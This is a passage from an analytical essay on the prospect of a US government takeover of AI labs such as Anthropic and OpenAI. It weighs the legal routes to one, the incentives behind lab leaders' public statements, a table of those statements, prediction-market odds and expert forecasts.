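2. In an ordinary company, the government would have to take a majority of the shares to get control. If there were 100 million shares at $2 each, 51 percent of them would cost it $102 million.
3. At Anthropic, it could get control by taking only the two special shares.
4. Those shares have no claim on the company's value, so a court might set their price far below $1.4 trillion.
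5. The other shareholders would keep their shares and might have a weak case for compensation. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors put its mission ahead of profit, and it has warned investors that the trust may act against their financial interests.

The fourth step has some legal support. In 1910 the Supreme Court held that compensation depends on what the owner has lost, "not what has the taker gained". The founders would lose a great deal of power, but it is hard to put a price on a share that can never earn anything. But a judge might decide that the government had in effect taken the whole company, especially if the ordinary shares collapsed. Porcaro accepts that the approach would be novel and courts might be skeptical. A president who acted alone would also face the argument that only Congress can authorize such a seizure.

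The larger problem is that the government would own the right to run Anthropic, but the engineers could leave, and the company would be worth much less to the state without them. A takeover like this would make most sense if the government mainly wanted to stop the company from doing something, or wanted the models it had already trained.

Porcaro's scenario suggests that the five percent proposal has little bearing on who controls a company. A government could accept $70 billion of Anthropic's ordinary shares without gaining any control, while two shares with no claim on the company's profits would let it choose the whole board. Founders at several AI companies have kept power in a few hands so that outside investors can't take over, which may have made it easier for a government to do so.

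### Preparing for a takeover, heading one off, or ignoring it?

A company preparing for a takeover would have to decide on what terms it would join a public project, who would hold its models, how its shareholders would be paid, and whether its staff would have to move. OpenAI came closest to settling these questions in 2018, when it promised in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. The promise could cover a government project, but OpenAI would judge whether that project's values were good enough. It also applies only if another project is ahead, and a government that took over the labs would be more likely to start with the leading lab.

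The policy papers look more like attempts to prevent a takeover. Each would give the public some of what a takeover might provide, such as safety checks or a share of the profits, while leaving the companies to build AGI. Anthropic's proposal would restrict the company more, because officials could take a model off the market. OpenAI's proposals would restrict it less, and the reported five percent stake would share its wealth but little control. Preventing a takeover may be the effect of these proposals but not necessarily the motive, since the companies might support them even if nobody had mentioned nationalization.

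In its prospectus, Anthropic mostly plans as if it will stay under private control and keep building frontier models itself. The company expects its founders' votes to determine shareholder decisions "for the foreseeable future". Mowshowitz adds that the founders will largely run the company until enough of them leave, when the trust will take over. He puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and he reads its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, slowing down only if the rest of the industry does too.

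Anthropic's filings don't prove that its leaders have dismissed the possibility of a government takeover. A prospectus has to describe the company as it is, and lawyers wouldn't let Amodei base it on a guess about what a future president might do. He could also expect the founders to keep their votes while officials gain more power over what the company may release. But he said on Bloomberg that private control of AI was "unstable", and the governance plan he is offering shareholders depends on that control lasting.

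## What incentives shape what leaders say in public?

Lab leaders have reasons both to exaggerate the chance of a government takeover and to play it down. For instance, they may want to sound calm during a share sale, or alarmed in order to look important. Most of their statements are also weak evidence of what they expect, because they lose very little by making them. Amodei has given up more for his positions than the others have, but those positions were about hacking and military use, not a forecast of what the government will do.

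### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Cheap talk can be informative if the speaker has no reason to mislead, as when someone tells a friend which train to catch. It is much less informative when people who don't believe the statement also have a reason to make it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much less. Suppose a government takeover happens in 20 out of 100 possible futures, and lab leaders privately expect one in exactly those 20.

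If leaders risk little by predicting a takeover, those who expect one might say so 60 percent of the time. Those who don't expect one might still predict it 40 percent of the time, because it makes their work sound important. If 20 of 100 possible futures include a takeover, the public would hear the prediction in 12 of those 20 and in 32 of the other 80. Someone who heard it should then put the chance of a takeover at 12 in 44, or 27 percent, which is only slightly higher than the initial 20 percent.

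Now suppose that a leader who made the prediction would lose a major investor. Fewer leaders would make it, perhaps 30 percent of those who expect a takeover and 5 percent of the rest. The public would hear it in 6 of the 20 futures with a takeover and in 4 of the 80 without one, so the chance of a takeover, given the prediction, would rise to 60 percent (6 of 10).

Predicting a takeover in public is better evidence that a leader believes it when the prediction has a downside for the leader, because the downside deters insincere leaders more than sincere ones. Leaders who believe the prediction are 1.5 times as likely to make it as those who don't when the downside is small, and six times as likely when it is large. A downside that deterred both groups equally would make no difference. When the downside is large, silence is weak evidence, because most leaders who expected a takeover would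 keep quiet. Silence should therefore lower the chance that a leader expects one only from 20 to 16 percent.

Real leaders also make mistakes, even when they are sincere. If they expected a takeover in 70 percent of the cases where one was coming and in 30 percent of the cases where it wasn't, a prediction that hurt the leader who made it would raise the estimated chance of a takeover to 31 percent instead of 60.

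### Reassuring investors

A chief executive who is selling shares has an incentive not to predict that the government will take over the company, and so to say nothing about state control or make it sound distant. This incentive was especially strong in June 2026, when Anthropic was preparing its share sale and the government had just forced Fable 5 offline. Semafor observed that it is hard to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion while a key product is off the market.

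Critics think investors have already changed what leaders say about jobs. David Sacks wrote that month that Altman and Amodei had "begun to walk back their claims of massive job loss". Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, connected the change to their planned share sales. If so, they might also soften other alarming forecasts for investors.

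The evidence on Amodei is mixed, because he became less committed to his estimate of job losses but kept warning about them. In November 2025 he was still saying that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. When Emily Chang asked him the following spring whether the figure was still 50 percent, he said he didn't know exactly, but that it was "still the same order of concern".

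Anthropic has also said things that investors might not welcome. Days after it confidentially filed for its share sale, it published a blog post suggesting that the world might benefit from slower AI development, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). It filed publicly in October, only weeks after Amodei argued in an essay for slowing the most advanced models, PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) noted. An executive who cared only about the share price would have waited. But the blog post made the slowdown conditional on rivals around the world agreeing to it and on a way to enforce it. Investors could reasonably assume that this wouldn't happen soon, so the post probably hurt Anthropic less than it seems.

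Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders are harsher. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they argue that the founders of both labs set out to protect the public from corporate AI and then gave in to the same market incentives as everyone else.

Amodei called private control of AI "unstable" in a television interview. Once Anthropic's shares are trading, saying this to shareholders could lower the share price, so if he repeats it on an earnings call, he probably believes it.

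### Winning government contracts

A lab that wants government work has a reason to praise the state's authority, talk about partnership, and avoid suggesting that officials might seize its technology. The contracts are fairly small. Anthropic's 2025 deal with the Pentagon was worth $200 million, less than half a percent of the $47 billion a year that the company was on course to earn by May 2026. But officials can hurt a lab's other business, as they showed in the Pentagon dispute, so their goodwill is worth much more than the contract.

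Alex Karp thinks labs that refuse military work risk a government takeover. He runs Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military. In early March 2026, at a summit held by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, he said that if Silicon Valley took away everyone's white-collar jobs and also chose to "screw the military", the result would be "nationalization of our technology". Gioino (2026) reported the remark on March 5 in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud*.

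Karp's reasoning was political. He expected AI to displace mainly highly educated people who lean Democratic, while a refusal to serve the military would anger the right. He thought the left and right would then agree on only one thing, that "people in our industry should be nationalized". According to Lichtenberg, Karp said on the technology show TBPN in June that he had been telling other technology leaders for six months that "we're going to be nationalized". If so, his warnings began around December 2025, before the Pentagon dispute became public.

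The left and right did come closer that June. On June 2, Bernie Sanders announced his bill for half-public ownership of the largest AI companies, and three days later Trump praised the idea of a public "partnership" with them. But both men talked mainly about sharing AI's wealth, and their ideas also covered OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic did refuse those terms, and officials responded by excluding the company. The part of Karp's warning about jobs and money has therefore held up better than the part about the military.

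Karp also had a business reason to want Anthropic to give in. Palantir's AI platform uses outside models, including Claude, in military work. Gioino points out that losing Claude would force Palantir to rebuild parts of the platform mid-contract.

A leader's deference to the government is more believable if it continues after the company loses its government contract. After the Pentagon blacklisted his company, Amodei told Chang that it was "not up to us" to decide which military operations could use Claude. He had little left to lose at the Pentagon, and Kahn (2026) writes in *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* that he hadn't done what technology executives usually do to win the administration's favor. Altman's similar statements about military authority are weaker evidence because he made them the day after he agreed a deal.

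### Shaping the rules

Large labs can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small one. A $10 million audit would hardly matter to Anthropic, but a startup with $20 million in the bank might not survive it. The leader of a large lab therefore has a reason to ask for regulation. Mentioning nationalization as the alternative helps, because it makes licensing or testing sound moderate.

The libertarian magazine Reason accused Amodei of doing this after he called for regulation on *60 Minutes* in November 2025. Its article *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* argued that new rules would benefit only Anthropic and other wealthy companies, by keeping out competitors who couldn't afford to comply. In the interview, Anderson Cooper had raised a similar criticism, that Amodei's warnings were "safety theater" and good for business. Amodei replied, "we're not always gonna be right,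 but we're calling it as best we can". Reason considered this reply evasive, and it doesn't address the argument that regulation would keep out competitors.

The exemptions Anthropic proposes for smaller companies are a better answer, because they would protect startups. But they would do less for a company just behind the leaders, which would have to follow the same rules with less money. Anthropic has the most reason to fear that kind of competitor.

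A company's support for a rule is more revealing if it continues after the rule has hurt the company. In June 2026, Anthropic still wanted a power to block releases after the Fable 5 restriction. Reason wrote its article before this happened, and the charge is weaker now, at least on blocking releases.

### Looking important

Saying that governments will want to seize a technology implies that it is extremely powerful, so a leader who wants attention, investment or a place in history has a reason to talk about a takeover. Forecasters outside the labs can have a similar reason, as Aschenbrenner does with his AGI investment fund. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", which Bloomberg Government describes as hyping its products "as so good that they're bad".

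Sacks wrote in June 2026 that labs invite nationalization when they compare AI to nuclear weapons and then race ahead with it. Amodei came close to that comparison in *Inside Anthropic*, where he likened selling AI chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

In a post on June 5, Sacks blamed the chief executives of AI companies for the popularity of Sanders's plan, saying they had stressed AI's risks without explaining its benefits. He wrote that he could "almost support" the plan "as a stupidity tax". But he opposed nationalization because a government could use AI to watch people and control what they read. Gizmodo (2026) replied that Sacks might as well have been criticizing Trump, his former boss, who was also considering government stakes.

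Sacks is probably right that frightening language makes state control easier to defend. But the restriction on Fable 5 followed from a technical flaw, which Amazon could have found even if Amodei had used milder language.

His criticism also conflicts with the charge that warnings about AI are marketing. If the warnings do invite nationalization, the founders could lose their companies by giving them. That risk would make the warnings a poor way to advertise and better evidence that the founders mean what they say. A critic could answer that the publicity is immediate, while a takeover may never happen.

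When Chang suggested to Amodei that his warnings about jobs were marketing, he said, "the idea that this is cheap marketing is itself cheap marketing". That reply offered little argument, but he gave more of one when she raised the same suspicion about Mythos, saying that withholding the model from the public had "hurt us enormously commercially". In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said Anthropic had also given up several hundred million dollars, a significant share of its revenue at the time, by cutting off customers in China.

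When a company gives up sales because of a danger, that is a good sign it believes the danger is real. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reports that even Sacks, who wants lighter regulation, has described Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon".

It's hard to tell how much Anthropic lost by holding back Mythos, though. Amodei gave no figure, and the company still used the model to speed up its own research. He also said Anthropic could be more careful because it was ahead commercially. Chang mentioned reports that Anthropic's servers were struggling to meet demand, and a company with more customers than it can serve loses less by holding back a product. The decision is still fairly strong evidence that Amodei thought Mythos was dangerous, but it doesn't show whether he expects the government to take over his company.

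### Keeping staff

AI researchers can easily find other jobs, so leaders have a reason to tell them what they want to hear. During the Pentagon dispute, many Google and OpenAI employees said in a letter that they wanted their companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands.

Anthropic gained something from its refusal. Semafor reported that most of the company's fights with the White House had improved its reputation among the engineers it was trying to recruit. That benefit partly offset the lost government business, which makes the refusal somewhat weaker evidence of Amodei's sincerity.

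The same incentive discourages leaders from supporting a government AGI project, which could bring security clearances, constant monitoring and the loss of foreign colleagues. Altman went against this incentive in February 2026 when he said such a project might be better, though some of his staff were already angry about the Pentagon deal. This is some evidence that he was sincere, although the word "might" made the remark easier to accept.

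Leaders are most believable when they tell their own staff something unwelcome in private. Altman did this in March, when he told employees that they had no say over military operations. Amodei may do it too, since he told Chang that he speaks to the whole company for an hour every two weeks, "totally uncensored". If recordings of those talks became public, they would show whether what he tells staff about the government matches what he says in public.

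### Avoiding blame

If an AI system does serious harm, its maker will be glad to have called for more government involvement beforehand. This incentive pushes leaders to call AI too important for any one company and to support more state control than they may want.

Some of Amodei's answers to Chang could be read this way. On job losses, he said Anthropic had to speak up and push for solutions, but that "ultimately, it's society to solve it". When she asked whether Claude had played a part in a US missile strike that reportedly hit a girls' school in Iran, he said he didn't know, and that a human had made the final decision.

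Both answers shift some responsibility away from Anthropic, but both are reasonable. A company can't set a country's tax or welfare policy, and Amodei had risked a great deal to keep humans in charge of decisions to use force. He couldn't easily have given a different answer about jobs, even if he had no interest in avoiding blame.

Leaders' positions on legal liability would distinguish the two motives better. A leader who mainly wanted to avoid blame would ask officials to approve a model and then argue that their approval protected the company from lawsuits, while one who sincerely wanted oversight would accept it and remain liable for any harm. Remaining liable would be a serious commitment. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. OpenAI's request in 2025 for protection from state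 AI laws suggests a wish to avoid blame, although any company would prefer one set of rules to fifty.

### Offering a partnership

Leaders who fear a government takeover have a reason to offer the government a smaller role first. This encourages them to praise partnership and to present a takeover as unnecessary.

Altman had the idea for OpenAI's share offer before the most obvious threats appeared, so the offer may not be the example it seems to be. According to Ma, Altman first suggested a government stake to Trump in early 2025. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic about a year later, and Sanders announced his bill after that. Altman may just have been offering a new president the kind of deal he likes. Lichtenberg cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the Trump administration holds stakes in about 20 private companies.

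Altman could also have had a financial motive. Lichtenberg writes that OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026 alone, and he calls a public stake in companies that lose so much money "a bailout in a blazer". A government that owned shares in OpenAI would lose money if the company failed, so officials might feel pressure to rescue it.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, objects that such a partnership is already a form of nationalization. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he rejects government stakes and profit-sharing even when AI companies propose them, because he thinks officials would end up choosing which companies and technologies to support. Officials couldn't do that with five percent of the shares alone, but a company that invites the government to become a shareholder will find it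 harder to argue later that the state should not own AI companies.

A leader who only wanted to prevent a government takeover would offer money and keep control, while one who sincerely wanted the public to share in decisions would also offer votes, board seats or some other way for the government to block decisions. The offer Altman discussed with officials was about sharing financial returns. He has also talked to Sanders, whose bill would give the public voting rights and seats on company boards. His position on those parts of the bill would show whether he wants the public to share in decisions or only in the returns.

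## How have expectations shifted since 2023, and how much are they worth as forecasts?

Lab leaders have hardly changed their public forecasts of a government takeover since 2023, mainly because they have made so few. Their requests to governments have changed more. By mid-2026, Hassabis and Amodei wanted specific national powers over AI releases, while Altman still preferred international inspectors. The leaders' knowledge of AI probably helps them predict when officials will become alarmed, but helps much less in predicting what officials will do.

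### The statements side by side

The table lists the main statements about who should control AGI development, starting with Musk's 2017 prediction for comparison. It leaves out remarks about research funding, military contracts and data centres.

| Date | Speaker | Kind | Likelihood | Desirability | Form of control | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2017 | Musk | Forecast | Will happen | Not given | Seizure of companies' AI | Not given |
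| May 2023 | Altman | Preference | Not given | Wanted | National licensing agency | Not given |
| May 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | Preference | Not given | Inspectors wanted, project an option | International inspectors or project | Not given |
| Aug 2023 | Amodei | Forecast | Expected | Wanted, if shared | "Substantial involvement" | Aug 2028 |
| Sept 2023 | Musk | Preference | Not given | Wanted | A "referee" | Not given |
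| Oct 2023 | Hassabis | Preference | Not given | Wanted | International safety research, perhaps inspectors | Not given |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | Forecast and preference | Expected | Wanted | US-directed consortium | 2027–28 |
| July 2024 | Altman | Preference | Not given | Wanted | US partnership with companies | Not given |
| Oct 2024 | Amodei | Preference | Not given | Wanted | Coalition of democracies | Not given |
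| Feb 2025 | Hassabis | Preference and forecast | "Very difficult" | Wanted | International project and inspectors | Not given |
| March 2025 | Wang | Warning | Not given | Opposed | US Manhattan Project | Not given |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Forecast | Most likely course | Disliked | Officials help run the leading lab | Oct 2027 |
| May 2025 | Altman | Warning | Not given | Opposed | National prior approval | Not given |
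| Nov 2025 | Sutskever | Forecast | Expected | Not given | Unspecified government action | Not given |
| Jan–June 2026 | Hassabis | Preference and forecast | "Very hard" | Wanted | International project | Not given |
| Feb 2026 | Amodei | Preference | Not given | Wanted | Federal transparency law, wider governance later | Not given |
| Feb 2026 | Altman | Preference and forecast | Not "super likely" | "Might be better" | Government project | Not given |
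| June 2026 | Amodei | Preference | Not given | Blocking wanted, takeover opposed | Federal power to block releases | Not given |
| June 2026 | Altman, Pachocki | Preference | Not given | Wanted | International coordinator | Not given |
| July 2026 | Altman (second-hand) | Preference or bargaining | Not given | Offered | Five percent US stake | Not given |
| July 2026 | Hassabis | Preference | Not given | Wanted | US standards body | End of 2026 |
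| July 2026 | Kokotajlo | Preference and forecast | 5–20 percent | Wanted | US–China deal, national regulation | Not given |
| Sept 2026 | Amodei | Preference | Not given | Wanted | Joint governance | Not given |
| Oct 2026 | Altman | Preference | Not given | Wanted | International inspectors | Not given |

Since 2023, lab leaders have made 20 of these statements and former OpenAI researchers have made three. Altman and Amodei made 13 of the leaders' 20, so any trend among the leaders mostly reflects what those two say.

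Nine of the 20 statements date from 2026, when interviewers and the public asked about state control far more often, so a simple count would show growing interest even if nobody had changed their mind. It is safer to compare what one person said at different times, or the share of statements that took a certain view.

### Do leaders think a takeover has become more likely?

The public record doesn't show a shift in expectations since 2023. Only five of the leaders' 20 statements give any idea of likelihood, and only Hassabis addressed likelihood more than once. He was as pessimistic in 2026 as in 2025, but about an international project rather than one government taking over the labs.

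Altman, Amodei and Sutskever have each made one forecast. No leader has made two comparable forecasts of a national takeover, so their forecasts don't show that they now think a takeover is more likely. They may still have become more worried in private.

Alex Karp of Palantir comes closest to being an exception, since he says he has told other technology leaders that nationalization is coming. But he doesn't run a frontier lab, and he has no earlier forecast to compare this one with. Among the researchers, Kokotajlo has changed his dates for AGI several times without publishing new dates for the political steps.

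### Have they moved from international bodies to national control?

Hassabis has partly changed his position. He asked for international bodies in the first three of his four statements and for an American one in the last. The change is in what he wants first, because he presents the American body as a start on shared international standards and was still describing his CERN idea a month earlier.

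Amodei has shifted less. In 2024 he wrote about a coalition of democracies, while in two of his three statements in 2026 he asked for federal rules. But the 2024 essay was about military and economic strategy, so the difference may reflect the topic rather than a change of view. In July 2026 he also signed the staff statement asking the US government to support an international effort.

If Altman has moved at all, he has moved the other way. In May 2023 he wanted both a national licensing agency and international inspectors. Two years later he opposed requiring national approval in advance, but he still wanted the inspectors in October 2026. His share offer is national, though it would give officials little control. The claim therefore holds for Hassabis, based on one statement, and holds weakly for Amodei, based on two. It fails for Altman, based on eight statements.

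### Do they now prefer partial control to nationalization?

None of the 20 statements clearly asks for or predicts full nationalization, although Altman's "government project" could include it.

The heavier forms of control (a state-directed consortium, nationalization or an international project) come up in three of the 11 statements from 2023 to 2025 and three of the nine from 2026. Both counts include statements that oppose such control. Including Altman's October talk would raise the 2026 count to four, because he also described a merger of the labs, though nobody reports him endorsing it. Either way, the numbers are too small to show a trend.

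However, leaders have become more precise about partial control. In 2023 Amodei expected "substantial involvement" of some kind. By 2026 he was specifying which dangers testers should look for and what should happen to a model that failed. He also rejected an outright takeover, but Emily Chang was the first interviewer known to have asked him about one so directly.

### What betting markets predict

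Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet real money, has a contract on whether the US government will take "operational control of any private AI company or project" before January 1, 2030. PredictMarketCap listed it at 37 percent on March 18, 2026, and Octagon AI listed it at 40 percent around June. Traders had exchanged only 419 contracts, each worth a dollar if it pays out, so one person with a few hundred dollars could have moved the price. The price fell nine points in April and recovered two days later for no known reason.

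"Any" company or project could include a small defense startup, so the contract might pay out without the government taking control of OpenAI or Anthropic. "Operational control" might also cover anything from replacing a chief executive to directing one training run.

Manifold, where people bet with play money, has several similar questions with different terms. *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* requires direct managerial authority, which "does not need to be complete but must be dominant". For *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?*, government power to override the company's leadership on deploying its models is enough. The June restriction on Fable 5 arguably gave officials that power for 18 days, so whoever settles the question will have to decide whether a temporary order counts.

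Another Manifold question, about when the first lab will be nationalized, excludes a relationship like the one between the government and military contractors. Aschenbrenner expects almost exactly that relationship, so people who bet on his forecast there would lose even if it came true.

The table gives the prices, along with one from Metaculus, a forecasting site where nobody bets.

| Question | Platform | Probability | Date | Participation |
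|---|---|---|---|---|
| US operational control of any AI company or project before 2030 | Kalshi | 40% | About June 2026 | 419 contracts |
| A top US lab nationalized by 2030 | Manifold | 65% | About June 2026 | 39 forecasters |
| US functional control of Anthropic by the end of 2027 | Manifold | 14% | About April 2026 | 4 traders |
| US ownership or control of a major lab before 2029 | Manifold | 23% | 2025 | 9 traders |
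| "Soft nationalization" of any frontier company by 2030 | Manifold | 78% | 2025 | Very few traders |
| "Hard nationalization" of any frontier company by 2030 | Manifold | 47% | 2025 | Very few traders |
| US control of OpenAI or its major technologies before 2030 | Manifold | 37% | Late 2024 | 67 traders |
| First AGI built by a nationalized organization | Metaculus | 12% | Late 2024 | 69 forecasters |

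Much of the spread comes from how the questions are worded. Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* shows a 31-point gap between "soft" and "hard" nationalization for the same companies and the same deadline. For OpenAI alone, the figures were 49 percent for "soft" and 21 percent for "hard", and the separate question about "dominant" control was at 37 percent.

The questions also differ on whether a takeover must come before AGI. Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* counts a takeover only if it happens before the first AGI. If Greg Brockman is right that AGI has arrived, the answer is no, even if the government takes over later. Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* would count a takeover before or after the first AGI.

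If OpenAI went ahead and gave the government a five percent stake, that wouldn't by itself give officials operational control. It would still meet Kalshi's standard terms for "taking a stake", which include even warrants and options. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was staying out of the share plan.

One prediction market put the chance of a top US AI lab being nationalized by 2030 at 42 percent in early 2025. About a year later, Coinrithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* showed it at 65 percent. This rise is better evidence of a changed forecast than anything the leaders have said, though it comes from 39 people betting play money. Coinrithm lists no terms for the question, so the bettors may not all have had the same event in mind.

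The markets also aren't independent of the labs. The price for government control of OpenAI jumped 15 points when Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, although no government had acted. Citing that jump as support for his prediction would be circular.

### What experts predict

Anderson-Samways and Delaney (2025), in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, asked a more exact question. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy estimated the chance that a US-led project would build the first AI that makes research on AI algorithms ten times faster, assuming that someone in the United States builds it by the end of 2035.

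A project counts as US-led only if the government both decides when training starts and stops and acquires the finished model. A president's power to halt a company's training run would not be enough by itself, nor would a law requiring companies to hand over finished models.

On average, participants gave a US-led project a 34 percent chance, which they divided as follows:

- a government-led consortium of labs, 14 percent;
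- one company working under a voluntary contract, 9 percent;
- a government laboratory, 4 percent;
- nationalization of a company partway through the work, 4 percent;
- legal compulsion of a company, 3 percent.

So even these participants, who took the idea seriously, thought nationalization in the strict sense was unlikely. The 4 percent slightly understates the chance of nationalization in general, because a project combining several nationalized labs would count as a consortium.

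Anderson-Samways and Delaney gave the participants data on 35 earlier American innovations, which alone would suggest a higher total. The government had led 78 percent of the very expensive projects but only 23 percent of the important AI developments. Weighting the data's five categories equally gave an estimate of 59 percent. Participants who gave lower estimates argued that AI might move too fast for the government, that officials would rather leave the work to companies, and that Congress would struggle to find the money.

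The policy experts, some of whom had worked at the Pentagon, the CIA or AI companies, averaged 40 percent, compared with 28 percent for the forecasters. Participants were very unsure, with an average range of 11 to 61 percent, and three hours of discussion barely changed their estimates. Altman's remark that a government project isn't "super likely" is consistent with almost any probability in that range, so the workshop neither supports nor contradicts him.

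A larger survey covered a lighter form of control, and its forecasts were tested unusually soon. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) estimated when the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median forecast in both groups was a 50 percent chance by 2030, and the experts gave a 25 percent chance by 2028.

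The survey closed on June 10, 2026. Two days later the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The institute ruled that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, but said it would watch what happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The forecasts may still prove right under the survey's criteria, but most of these experts would probably have been surprised by something so close to the event that same week.

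Foreign policy specialists seem more worried about governments losing power to companies than about governments taking companies over. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, collected 362 responses between April and June 2026, mostly from its own members. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that 75 percent expected companies and other nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state by 2035. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, they report that more than 60 percent thought nationalizing a lab would concentrate AI in fewer hands, but the council presented nationalization only as a hypothetical and did not ask how likely it was. Both could happen, because a government that is losing leverage to a company has more reason to seize it.

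### Does skill at predicting AI carry over to politics?

Lab leaders have been good at predicting AI progress itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders predicted for the next six months took six to 18 months to happen.

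Those results are about test scores, revenue and economic effects, but they are still relevant to politics. Superforecasters have the best record on geopolitical events, yet they were among the worst at forecasting AI. Since their skill didn't carry over, it would be odd to assume that people who forecast AI well can also forecast politics.

In late 2024 the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize problems, but by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of important open problems. Eric Schmidt was among the few who expected this. He and Wang also co-wrote the paper that warned against a Manhattan Project for AGI, but being right about mathematics doesn't show that he is right about how China would respond to such a project.

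Todd's scoring also suggests that society reacts to AI more slowly than AI improves. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, even though they underestimated the technology. Todd rates *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of AI progress, but its political predictions, like Aschenbrenner's, have been less accurate than its technical ones. These are only two cases, but they come closest to a direct test because the same people predicted both the technology and the politics.

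Leaders' errors about AI are also easier to correct for than their errors about politics. If their AI forecasts are always a little early, a reader can add some time. Aschenbrenner's political errors went in both directions, since a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI sooner than he expected, but Congress still hasn't funded one.

### What leaders know and what they don't

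The best reason to listen to lab leaders is that they learn some important things first. They see a dangerous model months before the public does, so they can guess when it will shock officials. They also negotiate with those officials, as Amodei did with the Pentagon and Altman did over a government stake.

But leaders with this access were still surprised. The June restriction jolted Hassabis, and Amodei had expected the first serious warning to come from biology rather than hacking. Whether the state takes over a lab depends on presidents, elections, courts and perhaps a war, and running an AI company doesn't give anyone special knowledge of them.

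Based on the workshop's figures, uncertainty about politics affects the forecast more than what a leader sees inside the lab. Suppose that inside knowledge raises a leader's estimate of the chance that the research-accelerating AI arrives in the United States by 2035 from 70 to 90 percent. If a US-led project would build it 34 percent of the time, the overall chance of such a project rises by seven points, from 24 to 31 percent. But if the political estimate varies across the participants' range of 11 to 61 percent, the overall chance could be anywhere from 10 to 55 percent, a 45-point range, even with the chance of arrival fixed at 90 percent.

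Political experts may not be much better, though. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, as Harford (2026) recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in a large tournament on existential risks, specialists were about as accurate as superforecasters on short-run questions in their own field. Lab leaders' lack of political training is therefore a reason to distrust their confident predictions, but it doesn't mean that anyone else knows what will happen.

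The one political question that leaders can answer better than anyone is whether their own companies would agree to a takeover. The two most likely routes in the workshop, a consortium and a contract, make up 23 of the 34 points, and both would be much easier with the labs' consent. A chief executive who said "we would join a US-led project if Congress created one" would tell the public something useful, even if they said it partly because it committed them to nothing. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis don't seem to have said whether they would join.
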